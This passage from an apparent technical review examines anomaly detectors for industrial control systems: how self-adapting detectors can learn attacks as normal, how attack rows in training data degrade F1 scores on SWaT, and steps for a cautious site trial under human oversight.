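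Most of the gain comes from adapting at all, since M2N2 does nearly as well as CANDI and slightly better at 5%. Adaptation also seems to fix the threshold more than the model. At 0.5%, CANDI more than doubles F1 but raises AUPRC only from 0.719 to 0.779, so the original scores already separated attacks from normal data fairly well. The comparison lacks the natural baseline, a version that only recalculates the threshold.

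A detector that learns from presumed false alarms may learn to accept real anomalies. On two server recordings from the SMD dataset, about 10% and 25% of the presumed false alarms that CANDI learned from were genuine anomalies. Detection still improved overall, which the paper takes as a sign that the method tolerates some errors. But on the first recording, the windows used for learning included 675 of the 943 anomalous windows the detector was meant to catch, although these made up only 3.5% of the learning material.

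That may be acceptable for a server fault. But in a plant under attack, an alarm could fade because the detector has adapted to the attack, and a longer attack gives it more time to adapt. The SWaT results don't show how many attack windows CANDI learned from, which would be worth checking event by event.

### Attacks hidden in the training data

A detector that learns only from normal operation depends on someone having checked that its training data is normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tests what happens when this check fails. The study mixes attack rows from SWaT into the normal training data, retrains the detectors and measures F1 on clean test data. It expresses the amount of contamination as a percentage of the normal training rows.

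| Detector | F1, clean training | F1, 1% random attack rows | Largest fall in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.440 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.398 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.305 | 0.674 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.848 | 0.335 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | – | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | – | 0.045 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.733 | – | 0.000 |

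Adding 1% attack rows was enough to reverse the ranking. A plain autoencoder's score fell more gradually, from 0.867 to about 0.57 with 10% added. Adding mild random noise to the normal readings instead of attack rows made little difference to any detector's score.

The nearest-neighbour method fails because a few training rows from an attack make the rest of that attack look familiar. PCA's components depend on all the rows, so 1% of the rows can't change them much unless those rows contain extreme values. The paper cites earlier work in which attackers distorted PCA with carefully chosen data, so PCA's stability under accidental contamination here doesn't mean it would withstand every deliberate attempt.

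The experiment is harsh in that the added rows come from the same attacks as the test rows, because most of the detectors use a random split. In the full training pool, 1% is 2,767 attack rows, or about one for every 20 seconds of attack in the recording. The results apply to an intruder who was active during the recording and later repeats the same attack, but less so if the intruder later tries something new.

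The experiment is also easier than real use, because the researchers set each threshold with clean, labelled attack data. A plant owner would not have the labels and could not be sure that the data were clean.

### Running a trial at a site

Each site has to find out how a detector behaves on its own equipment. The following steps draw on the results above and can be checked against the joint guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies issued in December 2025. Under that guidance, owners should understand the risks of AI, assess whether it suits the task, set up governance with continuous testing, and keep human oversight. The guidance covers all uses of AI in plants, so each site has to decide the numbers.

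The trial starts with silent running. The detector receives a copy of the live data through a connection that can't send anything back to the controllers, and it logs its alarms without showing them to operators. An engineer later compares the log with maintenance records and shift notes. This stage should cover weekends, cleaning cycles, maintenance and at least one start-up, which both 2026 plant studies lack.

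How long the test should last depends on the false-alarm rate the site wants to confirm. If false alarms occur independently and none occurs in *n* days, the true rate is below about 3/*n* a day with 95% confidence. Thirty days without a false alarm therefore show only that the rate is below about one every ten days. Koistinen and colleagues cite a view that even one every six months can be too many in industry, and confirming a rate below that would take about 18 months without a false alarm.

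The site should declare its alarm budget and define what counts as one alarm before the silent running begins. It then sets the threshold on earlier normal data and keeps it fixed during the trial. If the detector exceeds the budget, that is a result of the trial. The team can then choose a new threshold but needs new data to test it.

Real attacks are rare, so silent running can measure false alarms but seldom detection. To test detection, engineers can first add disturbances to a copy of the live data, as Blakely did, with no risk to the plant. The disturbances should include a constant offset, a frozen reading, a slow drift and a replay, because different detectors miss different ones. These tests don't show how the controllers would respond, so a few physical tests should follow, such as a small set-point change within normal limits or a valve that moves late. The operators must agree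 to each test beforehand and be able to stop it, and no test may involve the safety systems.

A few tests give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the detector finds nine disturbances out of ten, its true rate could be from about 55% to almost 100%. Staged attacks also don't represent an attacker who knows the detector and plans to evade it.

The site needs written rules for retraining before the first alarm, when staff may be tempted to retrain the model. The rules should state what triggers retraining, such as a replaced pump or a lasting rise in scores, and who approves it. Data from around an unexplained alarm should stay out of the training set until someone has found the cause, and the same restriction should apply to automatic adaptation. After each update, the team should rerun the saved disturbances as well as check for false alarms, because Koistinen and colleagues'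 retrained model passed the false-alarm check but failed the disturbance test. The previous model should remain available in case the new one does worse. The guidance's call for continuous testing supports these rules, though a plant that adapts its model every hour would have to automate most of them.

Operators should see the alarms only after this, and the trial team should record how long they take to reach a decision on each one, whether the decision is right, and what they would have done without the detector. Operators also need to know what to check first. For example, a small set-point change could be an attack or a colleague's adjustment, and the shift log may quickly show which. Raman and colleagues note that most detectors can't distinguish an attack from a fault, so the response plan has to involve both maintenance and security staff. This is consistent with the guidance that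 owners should include AI systems in their incident response plans and keep people in charge of decisions. The detector should not be able to stop a pump or close a valve, because even a good one will sometimes be wrong.
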